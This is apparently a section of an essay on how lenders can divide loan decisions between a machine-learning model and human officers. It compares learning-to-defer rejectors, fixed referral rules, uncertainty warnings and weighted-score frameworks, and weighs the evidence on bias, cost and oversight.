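A lender can instead train a second model to decide whether the first model or an expert should handle each case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) calls the second model a rejector and the first a classifier. The method trains them together to minimize average loss, counting the classifier's loss on the cases it decides and the expert's loss on the cases the rejector passes on.

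*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) assigns the expert a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, plus a penalty that can cover the expense of asking. With a penalty of 40 / 2,000 = 0.02 on every referral, and none when the model decides, this becomes the basic rule. The advantage is that the rejector can learn where officers do well. For example, it might send them self-employed applicants and leave those with long credit histories to the model, even if the model is equally uncertain about both.

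To learn this, the rejector needs files for which the lender knows both what an officer would have predicted and what happened, and lenders rarely have both. The 2022 paper lists the availability of such data as one of two main obstacles. The other is that the loss function is mathematically difficult to minimise.

The differences that matter are also small. If the model and the officers are each wrong about a quarter of the time, detecting a two-point difference takes about

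(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 0.02² ≈ 7,350

decisions by each, for every kind of case. Detecting a half-point difference takes 16 times as many. A lender that takes harm to applicants seriously therefore has to measure its officers more precisely, although comparing officers and the model on the same files would reduce the number.

With several officers, the system can also choose which one should see a file. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) develops a method for this that accounts for unequal error costs and limits on each expert's workload. It trains the classifier and the rejector separately to cope with limited data. Workload limits mean that a file can pass the threshold and still not be reviewed. If 300 files pass and officers have time for 100, the lender should pick the 100 with the largest expected savings. Files from a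 group the model handles slightly badly could then go unreviewed every day.

An officer's error rate may also change once the system is running. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a formal model to predict that people have less reason to pay attention as an AI system improves, so a person and a better system can produce worse results together. A rejector trained while officers were careful would then keep sending them files after their attention had slipped.

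### Fixed rules

A fixed rule specifies which kinds of case a person must consider. A lender might refer to an officer every refusal, or every applicant who disputes a fact in their file. It could also ask applicants to explain missed payments and refer anyone who gives a reason. The lender does not need to estimate its officers' error rates, and it can write moral reasons for referral into the rule.

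The basic rule can still show how many errors such a policy would have to prevent. If the model would refuse 3,000 applicants a year and officers review them all at £40 each, the reviews cost £120,000 a year. That is worth spending if they prevent more than 60 errors costing £2,000 each, or more than 15 costing £8,000 each.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man*, a working paper by Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), gives some evidence about where people add value. It uses records from a small-business lender whose officers saw an AI recommendation when making decisions. Officers added more to profits when they collected and used more soft information, which does not fit easily into a database, and less where there were agency problems, meaning conflicts between an employee's interests and the firm's. This supports referring applicants like the one with late wages to a person, though the paper measures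 profit rather than whether officers treated anyone more justly.

*Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (Arraiz, Bruhn and Ruiz-Ortega, 2026) studies a bank in Peru that tried a fixed rule in 2012 and 2013. Small-business owners took a test of personality, intelligence and integrity on a tablet. The bank automatically offered a loan to anyone who scored above a cut-off, with the size tied to the score, and loan officers assessed everyone else. The researchers compared men and women just above and just below the cut-off.

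Below the cut-off, officers offered loans to about 80% of both men and women. But 48% of the men took out a new loan from any lender within six months, and the rate for women was 18 percentage points lower after adjusting for differences such as sales. Among those who borrowed, women's loans were 61% smaller. Arraiz and colleagues think officers offered women worse terms. Above the cut-off, they found no significant gap in how often men and women took out loans or in loan size, and default did not rise.

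The comparison of take-up covers only 279 people, and the change in the gender gap at the cut-off was significant only at the 10% level. The bank was also new to lending to small firms, and Arraiz and colleagues suggest that more experienced officers might have shown less bias. Still, a lender could easily miss that, under the bank's rule, only the applicants who got a human review were exposed to an officer's prejudices. Those applicants also stood to gain from the review, because a fully automatic system might have refused them all, while the officers offered loans to four out of five.

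### Warnings that slow the person down

Sargeant and colleagues compare abstention with what they call selective friction. The officer always sees the prediction, but when the model is uncertain, a yellow flag warns him to take more care. The flag serves the same purpose as the formats that make people stop and think before they accept advice. It needs the same calibrated estimates as abstention, and officers must understand what it means. It also has to be fairly rare, because officers who see it on every other file will stop noticing it.

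Sargeant and colleagues describe the four possible results of a flag. If the model recommends refusal, the officer may follow it without thinking, or override it and lend because he has information the model lacks. If the model recommends approval, he may agree, or take the flag as a reason to refuse. They find this last case the most troubling, because an applicant the model recommended for approval could lose her loan to the officer's prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. If officers override more often for some groups than others, friction adds discrimination that was not in the model's recommendations.

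They support this worry with a study of bail judges, though they describe it as evidence about lenders. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Loan officers may be better or worse than judges, but the study is a good reason to check whose overrides help before giving all reviewers the same authority.

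Sargeant and colleagues conclude that friction is legally safer than abstention because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps the model's information. They do not claim that it leads to better decisions, and they ran no experiment. A flagged applicant may also wait longer if officers respond to the warning as intended, so the two processes could differ less in practice than in design.

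Sargeant and colleagues also point out that British data protection law gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, certain safeguards apply only to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". A lender might avoid those safeguards by showing an officer a flag, even if he approves whatever the model recommends. They suggest recording the level of uncertainty, whether the officer agreed, and his reasons. They think requiring reasons is probably the best protection against rubber-stamping, but say researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions.

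### Frameworks that promise a balance

Published business frameworks often go further and propose a complete system. Gupta and Gupta (2025), in *Balancing intelligence and intuition*, offer one for small and medium-sized firms choosing new technology. Their peer-reviewed article combines a model's score for each option with a score from the firm's own experts, and adds SHAP and LIME explanations:

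final score = α × AI score + (1 − α) × human score.

The weight α is supposed to fall when the decision is uncertain or complex, giving people more influence. In the worked example, a retailer chooses between five cloud computing providers with α fixed at 0.6. Microsoft Azure wins with a combined score of 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 × 0.87 = 0.882. But the example does not test the balance between the model and the experts, because both score Azure highest and it would win with any weight.

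Another table varies α using different scores. In it, Oracle ranks first when only the human score counts, and Amazon's AWS ranks first when α is 0.8 or more, although Gupta and Gupta write that Azure always ranks first. They say their experiments used simulated data, and they measured no moral outcome.

Adding scores is also a poor way to handle duties. Suppose a sixth provider breaks data protection law, so the experts mark it down to 0.5, but the model gives it 0.95. Its final score would be 0.77, slightly ahead of Google's 0.768. The retailer in the example requires compliance with the GDPR, but the published algorithm has no step that removes an option for failing to comply, so a firm using it would have to add one.

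In *Hardware-Optimized Explainable Machine Learning for Fair Predictive Decision Making in Business Applications*, Assiri (2026) balances competing goals within the model itself. Training minimises a weighted sum of prediction error, the gap in favourable predictions between groups, computing time and energy use. Assiri tested the framework on public data about income, credit and staff turnover. Its accuracy was 87.9%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary black-box model, and its index of disparity between groups was 0.15, compared with 0.31.

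The disparity index is relevant to fairness, but the framework involves no reviewer, so the results provide no evidence about anyone's moral judgement. Some other claims don't hold up. Assiri reports a 21.9% gain over the nearest competitor on an overall business index, but the scores of 0.86 and 0.78 differ by about 10%. The measure of explanation consistency is actually the average sensitivity of the predictions to the inputs. A higher value indicates less stability, because a small change in an applicant's file moves her score more.

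The best evidence that a person and a model can share lending decisions comes from two field experiments. *The Power of Disagreement*, a peer-reviewed paper, had evaluators assess loan applications with an algorithm, varying how much information they saw and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm made better decisions than either did alone. When the algorithm's output seemed contradictory, as it might if it recommended a refusal but listed mostly favourable facts, the evaluators disagreed with it at the right times.

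In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Tian Lu, who worked on the experiment, said that the gains came from a small number of overrides and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Showing people the rationale made their overrides more selective without greatly increasing how often they disagreed. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in risky approvals. This result is more favourable to explanations than the fraud trial's, possibly because the evaluators could use the rationale to spot inconsistencies. However, the interview includes no figures, and the overall fall in wrongful refusals may not have benefited every group.

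The second experiment, Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?*, did look at groups. Working with a large Asian microloan company, they found that evaluators became more accurate and less biased by gender when they had both a lot of information about applicants and explanations from the machine. But in the earlier Prosper experiment, explanations led lay people to approve fewer women, perhaps because they had so few facts to check the model against. Lu worked on both field experiments, and other researchers would need to repeat them with other lenders. Gender bias and wrongful refusals are moral outcomes, but neither experiment tested how evaluators weighed a reason such as late wages.
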